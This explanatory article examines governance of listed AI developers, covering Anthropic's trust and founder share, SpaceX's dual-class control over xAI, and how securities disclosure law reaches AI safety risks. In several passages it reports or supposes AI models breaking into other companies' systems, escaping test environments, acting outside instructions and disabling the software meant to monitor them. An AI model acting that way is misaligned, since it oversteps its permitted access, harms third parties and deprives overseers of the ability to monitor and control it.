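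The founders might then try to overrule the trust with the employees' help. Without that help, their 50.1% gives them control of three seats, which isn't enough to save Amodei or to dismiss him. If the other founders turned against him, they could replace three directors but would still need a fourth vote.

Stopping a release is harder because there is so little time. Executives plan the release, and the board can order them to wait, but the trustees can't. Libnanews describes the trustees' role as appointing and advising, without running the business or setting its strategy. If the trustees learned on a Monday of a dangerous release planned for Friday, they could urge the directors to stop it or threaten to remove them. But new directors would have to be found and elected, then meet and vote, which would probably take longer than the week. Advance notice of board actions would help only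 if the release was submitted to the board.

Suppose Amodei holds back a profitable model and the share price falls by a third. The pension fund could complain, vote against directors or sell its shares. None of this would force Anthropic to release the model, because the founders could defeat any shareholder proposal and re-elect their three directors. Only the board could reverse the delay, and the trust chooses most of its members, so the structure would work here as the founders intended.

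It would equally protect a decision by the founders to cut the testing short to beat a competitor, because the fund would have no vote with which to stop them. They have less to gain from doing so than most founders, because they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. But each held more than $18 billion in shares after the listing, so the remaining 20% was still worth more than $3.6 billion. The board could restrain them, and the trust could do so more slowly.

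### The safety committee and the nominating committee

The board's safety and risk committee has two members, whom KSL names as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan is used to paying for long tests because regulators must approve drugs before companies can sell them. Neither man made his career in AI research, and both would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them about a model.

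Two directors can't win a vote alone on a board of seven. To delay a release that the executives wanted, they would need either the support of two colleagues or authority that the board had delegated to the committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by comparison, has the power to stop a release on its own.

Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run the committee that proposes board members. Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She now helps to choose candidates for the board that oversees her and her brother.

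This probably matters most for the three seats the founders can fill anyway, since the trust has the final say on its own four. The other committees are more conventional. Financial Express reported that only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees, and that most of the board is independent. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Still, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of a trust it set up to be independent of management, and it has used the exemption to give a manager more influence.

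### Whether the trust is a safety body

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A governance body makes sure a company has competent directors who respect its purpose. To act as a safety body, the trust would also have to judge whether a particular model was safe to train or release, which takes technical knowledge and access to test results. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so its weaknesses would matter more over time.

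Anthropic had already described the trust in stronger terms when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, writing that the trust provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The cover of the registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise.

Bernanke's appointment fits Mowshowitz's description better than the company's. Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help Anthropic anticipate how advanced AI affects workforces and economies, which is very different from judging whether a model might escape its operators' control. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. But Paul Christiano, a trustee in 2023, had founded the Alignment Research Center, so the trust can recruit people with the relevant background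 when it wants to.

Trustees without technical training can still choose directors who have it, and can replace directors who ignore warnings. This could improve Anthropic's decisions over several years, but it would do little to catch a dangerous model in the week before its release. That is more worrying if one bad release could do irreversible damage.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, six weeks before the prospectus became public, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Observer reported that he presented Anthropic's pace until then as a middle course and as proof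 that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially.

Investors read something more limited in the prospectus. thezvi summarizes it as saying that Anthropic will admit the evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also told investors that its core plan was to "close the loop", meaning to have its models build better models, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed. That process would speed up the progress that Amodei wants to slow. Anthropic had already dropped its commitment to pause alone if its safeguards fell short.

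The two positions are consistent if slowing down alone would only let less careful developers take the lead. But together they weaken the argument for the share structure. Founders need protection from investors mainly so that they can accept a disadvantage their competitors don't. If every developer slowed down together, none would fall behind, and shareholders would have much less reason to object. A company that intends to slow down only in step with its rivals needs that protection less, though it would still need it to delay a single unsafe model.

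After the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Rzeczpospolita called the November models the company's first frontier release since Amodei's appeal, which is true only if Opus 5.5 isn't counted as a frontier model. Anthropic said the November models had passed rigorous safety and alignment tests, and that it had built new tools for evaluating models and monitoring them after release. These dates don't settle whether Anthropic slowed down. Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast", and Opus 5.5, released ten days after the essay, was almost certainly finished or nearly finished when he wrote it.

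He defended the company's record in a reply to Calvin by listing choices that lost it money or political goodwill. These included delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting both export controls and SB 53, a California AI safety law. He also cited a recent contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agreed that the losses were substantial but suspected that other considerations had forced the company's decision in several cases.

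The list is good evidence that the founders will sometimes give up revenue, but it doesn't show as clearly whether they needed the Class F share to do so. The delay to Mythos comes closest to the kind of decision the share is supposed to protect, and Anthropic made that decision as a private company, before the share existed.

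## The case for shareholder rights or outside authority

A critic can accept that Anthropic's founders gave up revenue they could have kept and still object that almost nobody outside the company could correct them if their judgment failed. Pension funds and corporate governance scholars want shareholders to have that power, with votes in proportion to the money they invest. Some members of Congress and advocacy groups want public authorities to have it instead, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm own no shares in the company that built it.

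### One person's control of SpaceX

Investors objected most to SpaceX. On 13 May, the leaders of three public pension systems in New York and California wrote to Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive. Relying on press reports about the confidential draft prospectus, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) called the planned structure "novel and extreme" in *Letter to SpaceX*. The prospectus, published a week later, confirmed most of what they had objected to.

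The Class A shares that SpaceX sold to the public carry one vote each, while Class B shares, most of which Musk owns, carry ten. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from an association of pension funds and other large investors, put his share of the vote at 85.1% before the offering. Artvoice's *SpaceX Stock Debuts Tomorrow* (2026) put it at more than 82% afterwards. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chair, and he controls 93.6% of that class, according to a *Financial Times* report that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted in a letter to the SEC.

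Musk could sell most of his shares without losing control. *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, by the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel, calculates that he would need about 9.1% of the company if he were the only Class B holder. Each of his shares would carry ten times the votes of a public share, so slightly more than ten shares in every 110 would give him a majority of the votes. The paper predates the prospectus, whose terms go further. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists, so in principle Musk could keep a majority of the board with much less than 9.1%.

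Selling shares would also change Musk's incentives. Bebchuk and Kastiel show that a controller who owns a fraction α of a company gains from any decision that brings him a private benefit B, as long as the total loss to shareholders is less than B/α. Suppose rushing out an xAI model would be worth $1 billion to Musk's other businesses. If he owned 40% of SpaceX, he would gain unless the release cost SpaceX's shareholders more than $2.5 billion. If he owned 9.1%, that threshold would rise to almost $11 billion.

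Many buyers trusted Musk enough to accept SpaceX's governance, but *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) argues that even they can't know whether he will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. The prospectus also doesn't identify who would control his shares if he died, so the public doesn't know who might one day have final authority over the company's frontier AI models.

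The pension leaders wanted one vote per share or, failing that, an end to the extra votes within seven years of the listing. Musk would have been hard to outvote even with equal votes. The pension leaders put his stake at about 42% of the company, so if every share were voted, his opponents would need about 86% of the rest to beat him. A seven-year limit would leave him in charge until 2033, which would help little if the most dangerous models arrive before then. The pension leaders also asked for a mostly independent board and a chair other than the chief executive, which could have put people somewhat independent of Musk in charge of overseeing xAI much sooner.

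SpaceX's representatives did not respond to questions about the letter, according to CNA's *Exclusive-New York, California pension leaders oppose 'extreme' SpaceX control structure*. SpaceX listed in June with both classes of shares.

### Limits on lawsuits and proposals

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas has since let companies make it harder for shareholders to sue. At SpaceX, an investor needs 3% of the shares to bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. At the listing valuation of $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake was worth about $53 billion. A new investor would have had to buy roughly 70% of the $75 billion offering to qualify.

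Shareholder proposals face a similar barrier. At SpaceX, the proposer must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. A pension fund that wanted a vote on how xAI tests its models would almost certainly fail to get one. Even a losing proposal can show a board how many of its investors are worried, but SpaceX's rules mostly prevent that too. At Anthropic, a proposal can't pass if the founders vote their 50.1% against it.

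SpaceX shareholders who sue on their own behalf must go first to the Texas Business Court. Arbitration is a fallback that applies only after a final court ruling, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Warren argued that the fallback would become the only route for federal securities claims, because the Texas court has no jurisdiction over them. SpaceX described the law on this point as unsettled. Either way, shareholders give up jury trials and class actions. Class actions let thousands of people with small losses share lawyers, and few people who lost $2,000 would hire a lawyer on their own.

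The Council of Institutional Investors raised the problem that early insider sales can weaken other investors' legal claims. Section 11 of the Securities Act gives investors a strong claim over a material falsehood in a registration statement, but only if they can trace their shares to that statement. Tracing becomes practically impossible once insiders sell older shares into the same market. Companies usually prevent such sales for 180 days, but SpaceX let holders other than Musk and certain large investors sell in stages, starting with up to 20% of their shares shortly after its second-quarter results. If the prospectus had misdescribed what xAI's models could do, someone who bought shares in October might have had no Section 11 claim.

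These restrictions matter for safety even if shareholders care only about money. The threat of lawsuits gives executives a reason to be open about a dangerous model, and the restrictions weaken that threat.

### A milder response to Anthropic

The Council of Institutional Investors has been more patient with Anthropic. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, said the group would "wait and see" how the structure worked, but added that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves", according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*.

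Anthropic's structure separates voting power from financial interest more completely than SpaceX's, because the founders' special share carries no claim on profits. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a 2024 paper for investors, lists golden shares (single shares with special powers) and votes without equity among nine forms of "stealth dual class" stock. But Anthropic spreads control among seven founders and a trust, and it has no equivalent of the reported SpaceX rule that lets the chief executive veto his own removal.

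The trust, however, fills only three of its four board seats by itself. It also nominates the fourth director, but needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove that person. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders are expected to control that committee. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told DT Next that such changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed.

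If the founders and the trust disagreed about dismissing Dario Amodei, that director could cast the deciding vote, and the trust couldn't appoint a more willing one on its own. Shareholders with equal votes could break such a deadlock, but it is much less clear that they would do so in favour of safety.

### What shareholders would ask for

The best reason to expect caution from shareholders is that large ones own shares across the whole market. Suppose a pension fund holds 1% of an AI developer and 1% of every other listed company. An early release would add $20 billion to the developer's value but carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that costs the other companies $5 trillion. The fund would gain $200 million on the developer but lose an average of $500 million on its other holdings, so it should vote to wait. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer would gain from going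 ahead.

The numbers are invented, and different numbers would reverse the answer. The same fund probably owns chipmakers, cloud companies and customers that profit when AI improves quickly. It also counts only damage that lowers the value of its own portfolio, and most deaths don't. The argument works best for accidents that are large enough to damage the whole economy and likely enough for a fund manager to take seriously, so it depends heavily on estimates that nobody can check.

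Investors' behavior in 2026 gives this argument little support. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the company's listing, and few of them asked about its governance. He told DT Next that Anthropic would sometimes choose safety over money and that this might put some investors off. The pension leaders made six demands of SpaceX, and none concerned how xAI tests or releases its models. Sulaeman's (2026) opinion piece, *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision*, came closer, warning that a race to capture gains shouldn't ignore costs that fall on people outside the company.

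Investors do care about incidents that could slow a company down. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* that the more immediate issue was how "model misbehavior" would affect AI companies' ability to scale. Such an investor would support spending money to stop a model from breaking into customers' systems, because customers would leave. The same investor has much less reason to give up a year of growth to avoid a disaster that probably won't happen. Equal votes might therefore improve the handling of frequent, visible failures while adding pressure to release models whose risks are rare and extreme.

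### Whether investors can decline to buy

Defenders of founder control answer that nobody has to buy the shares. Investors who dislike the terms can stay away or pay less, so a founder who keeps too much power has to sell shares at a lower price.

Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt that this is enough of a deterrent. In their example, a bad structure gives Musk $100 million in private benefits but costs all shareholders a total of $200 million. With a 40% stake, he bears $80 million of the loss and comes out $20 million ahead, even if the market prices the shares perfectly. The other early shareholders bear most of the loss.

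Some funds with governance rules were sitting out the SpaceX offering, according to Artvoice, which cited a Bloomberg report. The day before the listing, the index company MSCI gave SpaceX its lowest sustainability grade, according to Intelligize's *Corporate Governance Rockets to Top of Shareholder Concerns*. SpaceX still raised its $75 billion, with up to 30% of the shares set aside for individual investors. Intelligize also found that 20% of companies going public in 2025 had unequal voting rights, up from 9% two decades earlier, so refusals haven't discouraged other founders much.

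Index funds have less freedom to refuse a stock because they buy whatever their index contains. Nasdaq changed its rules in May so that the largest new companies could join the Nasdaq-100 after days of trading. S&P Dow Jones considered similar changes for the S&P 500 but rejected them in June, keeping its requirements for a year of trading and a record of profits. Warren cited analysts' conservative estimates that index funds would have to buy $15 billion to $30 billion of SpaceX stock in the months after it joined the main indexes. The pension leaders expected to become shareholders this way, whatever they thought of Musk's terms. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a partner at the investment firm 1789 Capital, described similar pressure to buy Anthropic, telling DT Next that "you have to own it" and that the question is at what price.

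A lower share price also compensates only the people who buy shares. If a company's structure makes a dangerous release more likely, investors can demand a discount, but the discount doesn't help a hospital that loses its computer systems because of the release.

### Appeals to regulators, Congress and the courts

The main argument for outside authority is that founders and shareholders both profit when a model sells, while most of the people exposed to its risks have no vote in the company under any share structure. A developer can also change its own safety promises, but it can't repeal a law that requires the same thing. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Anthropic that in 2023 it had committed to pause scaling when it couldn't comply with its safety procedures. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

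Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause advanced AI development (TechRepublic, *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development*). In August, House members asked the Speaker in a letter for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, citing the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Inquiries and hearings can bring out documents and testimony, but none of these legislators can stop a company from selling shares unless Congress passes a law.

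The SEC can delay an offering, at least for a time, because a company needs it to declare the registration effective. On 9 June, Warren asked the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, to delay SpaceX's offering. She wanted the agency to investigate whether index funds were protecting their investors, and she wanted SpaceX to explain its valuation, clarify the risks of Musk's control and drop mandatory arbitration. She argued that the law requires the SEC to consider the public interest and the protection of investors before it lets an offering proceed, but SpaceX listed within days of her request.

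In May, before OpenAI submitted its draft, ten state attorneys general wrote to Atkins. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported that they asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's filings because of reported ties between Sam Altman's personal investments and companies that OpenAI does business with. They feared that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the stock.

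Warren and the attorneys general were trying to protect savers. Even if the SEC had done everything they asked, it would have examined valuations, conflicts of interest and shareholder rights, but nobody would have tested a model. The SEC is the agency best placed to delay a listing, but it has neither the mandate nor the expertise to decide whether the company's AI is safe.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI developers, which became public in September, could reach further into their conduct. The commission can demand documents and sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but it doesn't approve share sales. A court could also order a developer to pay damages or change its conduct. When Anthropic listed, it faced a lawsuit from a coalition of advocacy groups. According to the journalist Andrew Moran, the groups alleged that Anthropic and other developers knowingly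 built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The suit didn't stop the listing, and a case about harm that hasn't happened may be hard to win.

Employees know the most about the models but have the least formal power. An employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July, and DT Next reported in November that some of Anthropic's staff wanted the company to slow the training of new models. Employees can't block a listing, but they can resign or speak out, and a developer that needs scarce researchers may listen to them more readily than to a senator.

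### What happened when the government stepped in

Public authorities can act quickly when they have the power. In June, the month Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It restored access gradually after negotiations. Around the same time, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials.

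Anthropic's trust could hardly have acted that fast by replacing directors, and shareholders couldn't have done it at all. The order also shows that the government can restrain a developer without interfering with its share sale, since Anthropic still went public five months later.

But the order was a poor match for the danger because it covered only foreign nationals. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using both models. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats pressed the administration about oversight that his office described as unpredictable, with opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The White House's framework for reviewing models before release was voluntary.

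The senators belong to the opposition party and had their own reasons to criticise, but their complaint is serious. Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military use of its models. An administration that can shut off a model without published standards could use that power to punish a developer for a political quarrel, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had. Clear tests, and officials with the skill to run them, would meet much of this objection. Until the government has both, neither a developer nor the investors valuing its shares can know in advance which model the government will order shut off.

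## What securities law requires private and listed companies to disclose

Investors who can't outvote a founder and senators who can't stop a share sale could still put pressure on an AI developer if they knew enough about its models. A listing forces a company to publish more than it otherwise would, which is one of the better arguments for going public. How much more depends on rules that Congress, the SEC and the courts have written since 1933 to protect investors. These rules generally make a company disclose a fact only if it would matter to investors, so securities law usually lets a company keep a fact secret if it matters only to bystanders.

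| Stage | What the company must disclose | Who sees it | Main liability for misleading statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private | No general duty to publish; Rule 701 gives some information to employees paid in stock | Employees, and investors who negotiate for it | Rule 10b-5, which requires proof of intent or recklessness |
| Offering | Business, risks, known trends and audited accounts, under Regulation S-K Items 101, 105 and 303 and Rule 408 | Everyone | Sections 11 and 12(a)(2), which require no proof of intent |
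| Listed | Annual and quarterly reports, Form 8-K after certain events, and equal access to information under Regulation FD | Everyone | Mainly Rule 10b-5 |

AI safety statutes add separate duties, which don't depend on whether a developer has listed.

### What a private company can keep to itself

The rules for private share sales don't require companies to disclose any particular information to accredited investors, meaning institutions and people above certain levels of wealth or income. When OpenAI sells shares to a sovereign wealth fund, for example, the fund can ask for accounts and test results before it pays, and OpenAI can require it to keep them confidential. The company usually files a short public notice called Form D, which states the amount it is raising but has no section on what its models can do.

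Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, covers private sales of shares as well as public ones. It prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. In 2018 the SEC used this law against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million, for misleading investors about what its machines could do. An AI developer would take the same risk if it told a private investor that its models couldn't escape a test environment when its staff had seen one escape.

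Only people who bought or sold a company's shares can sue under Rule 10b-5. A hospital that relied on the same false assurance as investors did would have to sue under some other law. Investors must also prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless, which is difficult when most of the evidence is inside the company.

Employees of private companies get more information than the public does. Rule 701 lets a private company pay its staff in stock without registering the shares. If it sells more than $10 million of stock this way in 12 months, it must give the recipients financial statements no more than 180 days old and a description of the risks. Companies often post these documents on a password-protected site and require readers to keep them confidential, so employees may learn what their employer considers its main risks but can't share the documents with the press.

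A private company can also have to file public reports without selling shares to the public. Since 2012, the threshold has generally been 2,000 holders of record for a class of its stock, or 500 who aren't accredited investors. But the count leaves out employees who received their shares as pay, and a fund that pools money from thousands of people usually counts as one holder. A developer worth a trillion dollars can therefore stay private for a long time if it is careful about who buys its shares.

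### What a prospectus must contain

A company that sells shares to the public must follow Regulation S-K, which sets out what SEC filings must cover apart from the financial statements. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains that the regulation also governs annual, quarterly and event-driven reports after the listing.

Several items on the list could require a company to disclose a dangerous capability in its prospectus. Suppose a developer earns much of its revenue from a model that finds software flaws. Item 101, which covers the business, requires it to describe the model as a product. Item 105 requires it to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky, which might include criminals misusing the model. Item 303 covers known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material impact, so if officials have warned that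 they may restrict the model, the developer has to discuss the effect on its results.

None of these items requires the company to publish how many simulated attacks the model completed or which methods got around its safeguards. A sentence warning that misuse could harm the business might satisfy Item 105, even without the underlying test results that a researcher would want.

Rule 408 narrows this gap a little by requiring a company to add any further material information needed to keep the required statements from misleading readers. If a prospectus listed the safety tests that a model had passed but left out a more serious one that it had failed, Rule 408 would probably require the company to disclose the failure. The rule would be much less likely to require this if the prospectus described no tests at all, because there would be fewer statements that the omission could make misleading.

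The main penalty comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue the company, its directors, the underwriters and others if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules required. SEC Actions' *Omnicare* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that a buyer "need not prove" intent to deceive. The company is strictly liable, according to earlier Supreme Court cases cited in *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability for misleading statements* by Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents shareholders. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed what the document said. A director who never asked what the safety staff had found would struggle to show that, so Section 11 gives board members a personal reason to ask.

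Damages under Section 11 depend on the offering price. An investor who paid the offering price of $83 for an Anthropic share and sued when it was worth $60 could recover up to $23, unless the company proved that something else caused the fall. An investor who paid $107 on the first day could also recover no more than $23, even if she could trace her share to the offering, because the law counts the purchase price only up to the offering price. If the share were worth $90 when they sued, neither could recover anything. Section 11 is therefore a weak deterrent against a falsehood about a model while the share price stays well above the offering price.

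Section 12(a)(2) also covers what executives say when they present the offering. A buyer misled by a prospectus, or by an oral statement made in selling the shares, can return the shares and get the money back with interest. The seller can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care. Courts limit this right to public offerings, so Nvidia and the other partners that bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock privately can't use it.

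The SEC can hold up a sale if the disclosure is inadequate. The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) explains that a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, but that a company can include a clause delaying this until the agency approves an effective date. Warren cited a public-interest standard against SpaceX's offering, but courts have read that standard to cover only matters within the SEC's authority under the securities laws. That reading would make it hard for the SEC to refuse a developer whose prospectus accurately described a dangerous model.

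### When a fact is material

Most of these duties apply only to material facts. The Supreme Court set the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders should have been told before voting on a sale of their company's assets. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower standard because companies afraid of being sued might bury shareholders in trivial detail.

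That test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), Basic had denied holding merger talks and then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold between the denials and the announcement sued. The Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size, judged against the company as a whole.

An invented example shows how this might work at an AI developer. Suppose a company earns $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and one model brings in 40% of that. Safety staff estimate a 20% chance that the company will have to withdraw the model for a quarter. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the revenue at risk:

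0.20 × 0.40 × $17 billion = $1.36 billion, or 8% of the quarter's revenue.

If the staff put the chance at 2%, the result is ten times smaller:

0.02 × 0.40 × $17 billion = $136 million, or 0.8% of the quarter's revenue.

Many accountants treat 5% as a rough threshold, and these results fall on either side of it. But whether a loss exceeds 5% depends on the denominator. The larger loss is only 2% of $68 billion, the total for a full year at the same rate. A company that wanted to keep the risk out of its filings could choose a denominator that made the loss look small.

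Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), issued by the SEC's staff, warns against relying on percentage thresholds to judge whether an error in financial statements is material. It accepts 5% as a starting point but says that a smaller error could still be material if, for example, it hid a change in a trend, affected an important part of the business, concealed unlawful conduct or helped managers earn a bonus.

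Courts have applied this reasoning to prospectuses too. When the investment firm Blackstone went public in 2007, its prospectus left out problems at some of the companies it had invested in. The sums were small for a firm of its size, but in 2011 a federal appeals court in New York let the investors' lawsuit proceed, partly because the problems affected Blackstone's flagship business.

The 2% risk of withdrawal could be material for similar reasons. The model is the company's most important product, and withdrawing it would cost $6.8 billion in a single quarter, far more than the probability-weighted average of $136 million. The cause would also matter. If the model would be withdrawn because the company had broken a safety law, investors might reasonably doubt its other products and its managers. They would worry much less about a brief withdrawal to repair a billing fault.

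The Supreme Court took a similar view of scattered warnings in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx's cold remedy brought in about 70% of its sales, and the company had received reports of users losing their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that there were too few reports to be statistically significant, but the Court refused to make statistical significance the test of materiality. An AI developer that had received a few reports that its main model acted outside its instructions couldn't safely assume that the small number made them immaterial.

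The estimate is the weak point in the example, because nobody has a good record of how often companies withdraw frontier models. One employee might say 20% and another 2%, and outsiders would see neither figure. Injuries to people who don't own shares would also count under the law only to the extent that they affected the company's value, for example through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

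### Silence, opinions and risks that have already happened

A company doesn't have to disclose every material fact. The Supreme Court wrote in *Basic* that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Court explained the consequences of breaking such a duty.

Macquarie owned a business that stored oil products. In 2016 the United Nations adopted a limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, due to take effect in 2020. The limit threatened demand for one of the fuels the business stored. Epstein Becker Green's *Supreme Court Underscores Limited Applicability of Rule 10b-5(b) Omissions Claims* reports that the company didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were using less of its storage, its shares fell about 41%. Investors argued that Item 303 had required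 a warning.

The Court held unanimously that leaving out information required by Item 303 doesn't by itself support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. The omission must also make one of the company's statements misleading. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for Pure Omissions* notes that the Court didn't settle when a statement becomes a half-truth, or whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions. The SEC can still punish a company for violating Item 303.

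Suppose a listed developer finds that its main model sometimes disables the software meant to monitor it. If the next quarterly report doesn't mention monitoring, shareholders probably can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b), even if Item 303 required a warning. They have a much better case if the report praises the company's monitoring but omits the failures. A company worried about lawsuits can therefore protect itself by saying less about safety. Section 11 closes part of this gap for prospectuses, because it expressly covers the omission of facts that the rules required the company to state.

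Much of what a developer writes about safety is opinion, such as a belief that its safeguards are adequate. In *Omnicare* (2015), investors sued a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. The company had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal, but the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court decided that an honest opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion.

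The Court gave the example of a company that calls its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By analogy, investors would probably expect a developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are effective" to have tested them. If it hadn't, or if its own testers had concluded the opposite, the sentence could create liability. One employee's dissent probably wouldn't be enough to do so. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal's summary of the ruling (2015), an opinion isn't misleading simply because the company knows of "some fact cutting the other way". Safety staff often disagree, so this leaves a company considerable room to report the majority's view.

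Companies often write risk factors as hypotheticals, saying that hackers "could" steal data or a product "might" cause harm. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. In its next two quarterly reports, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let shareholders sue. It reasoned that describing an event as merely possible can mislead readers when it has already happened. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

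The same court went further in a 2023 ruling on Facebook. Facebook had warned that people could gain improper access to users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that it hadn't yet known of any damage to its business, but the court let the claim proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. Both rulings came before trial, so they establish that such claims can go ahead, and a company could still win on the evidence.

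After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI would be taking a serious legal risk if it told investors only that its models could one day enter another company's systems without permission. Courts outside California may be more lenient. In an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future that don't have to disclose present harm. But shareholders could probably sue OpenAI or Anthropic in California, where both have their headquarters.

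A 1995 law generally protects a listed company from liability to private investors for a forecast that proves wrong, if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. Congress excluded IPOs from this safe harbor. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no record of public forecasts that investors can check, and its owners have a strong motive to exaggerate. Courts may still excuse a forecast in a prospectus if specific warnings accompany it, but this protection is less certain.

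This gives a company going public a reason to avoid predictions, even useful ones. For example, a developer might expect its models to automate most of its research within two years, which investors and the public would want to know. If it says so in the prospectus and progress stalls, investors may sue. It could make the same prediction more safely a year after listing.

### What a company must report after listing

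A listed company files an annual report on Form 10-K, which includes audited accounts and updates much of the prospectus. It currently files three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q, in which it must disclose material changes to its risk factors. The chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify these reports. If Anthropic's fiscal year is the calendar year, its first annual report should be due around the end of March 2027.

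Between these reports, the company must file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after certain events, such as bankruptcy, the departure of a director or the signing of a major contract outside the ordinary course of business. The events that require a filing don't include finding that a model can help someone make a weapon, or pausing a training run because the model misbehaved. A company may report these voluntarily.

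Nasdaq's own rules go further on paper, requiring listed companies to promptly disclose any material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares, except in unusual circumstances. But shareholders generally can't sue over a breach of an exchange's rules, and Nasdaq's main penalties are halting trading or removing the company from the exchange. Nasdaq would probably hesitate to remove a trillion-dollar company over a late announcement.

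The SEC added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K in 2023 to cover cyberattacks. A company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone the report if it would endanger national security or public safety.

The item fits poorly when a company's model breaks into someone else's system. It covers unauthorized events "on or conducted through" the company's information systems, and an attack by a model running on its developer's computers would seem to meet that condition. But the event must also endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If the model only took files from the other system, the developer could argue that its own systems were never in danger.

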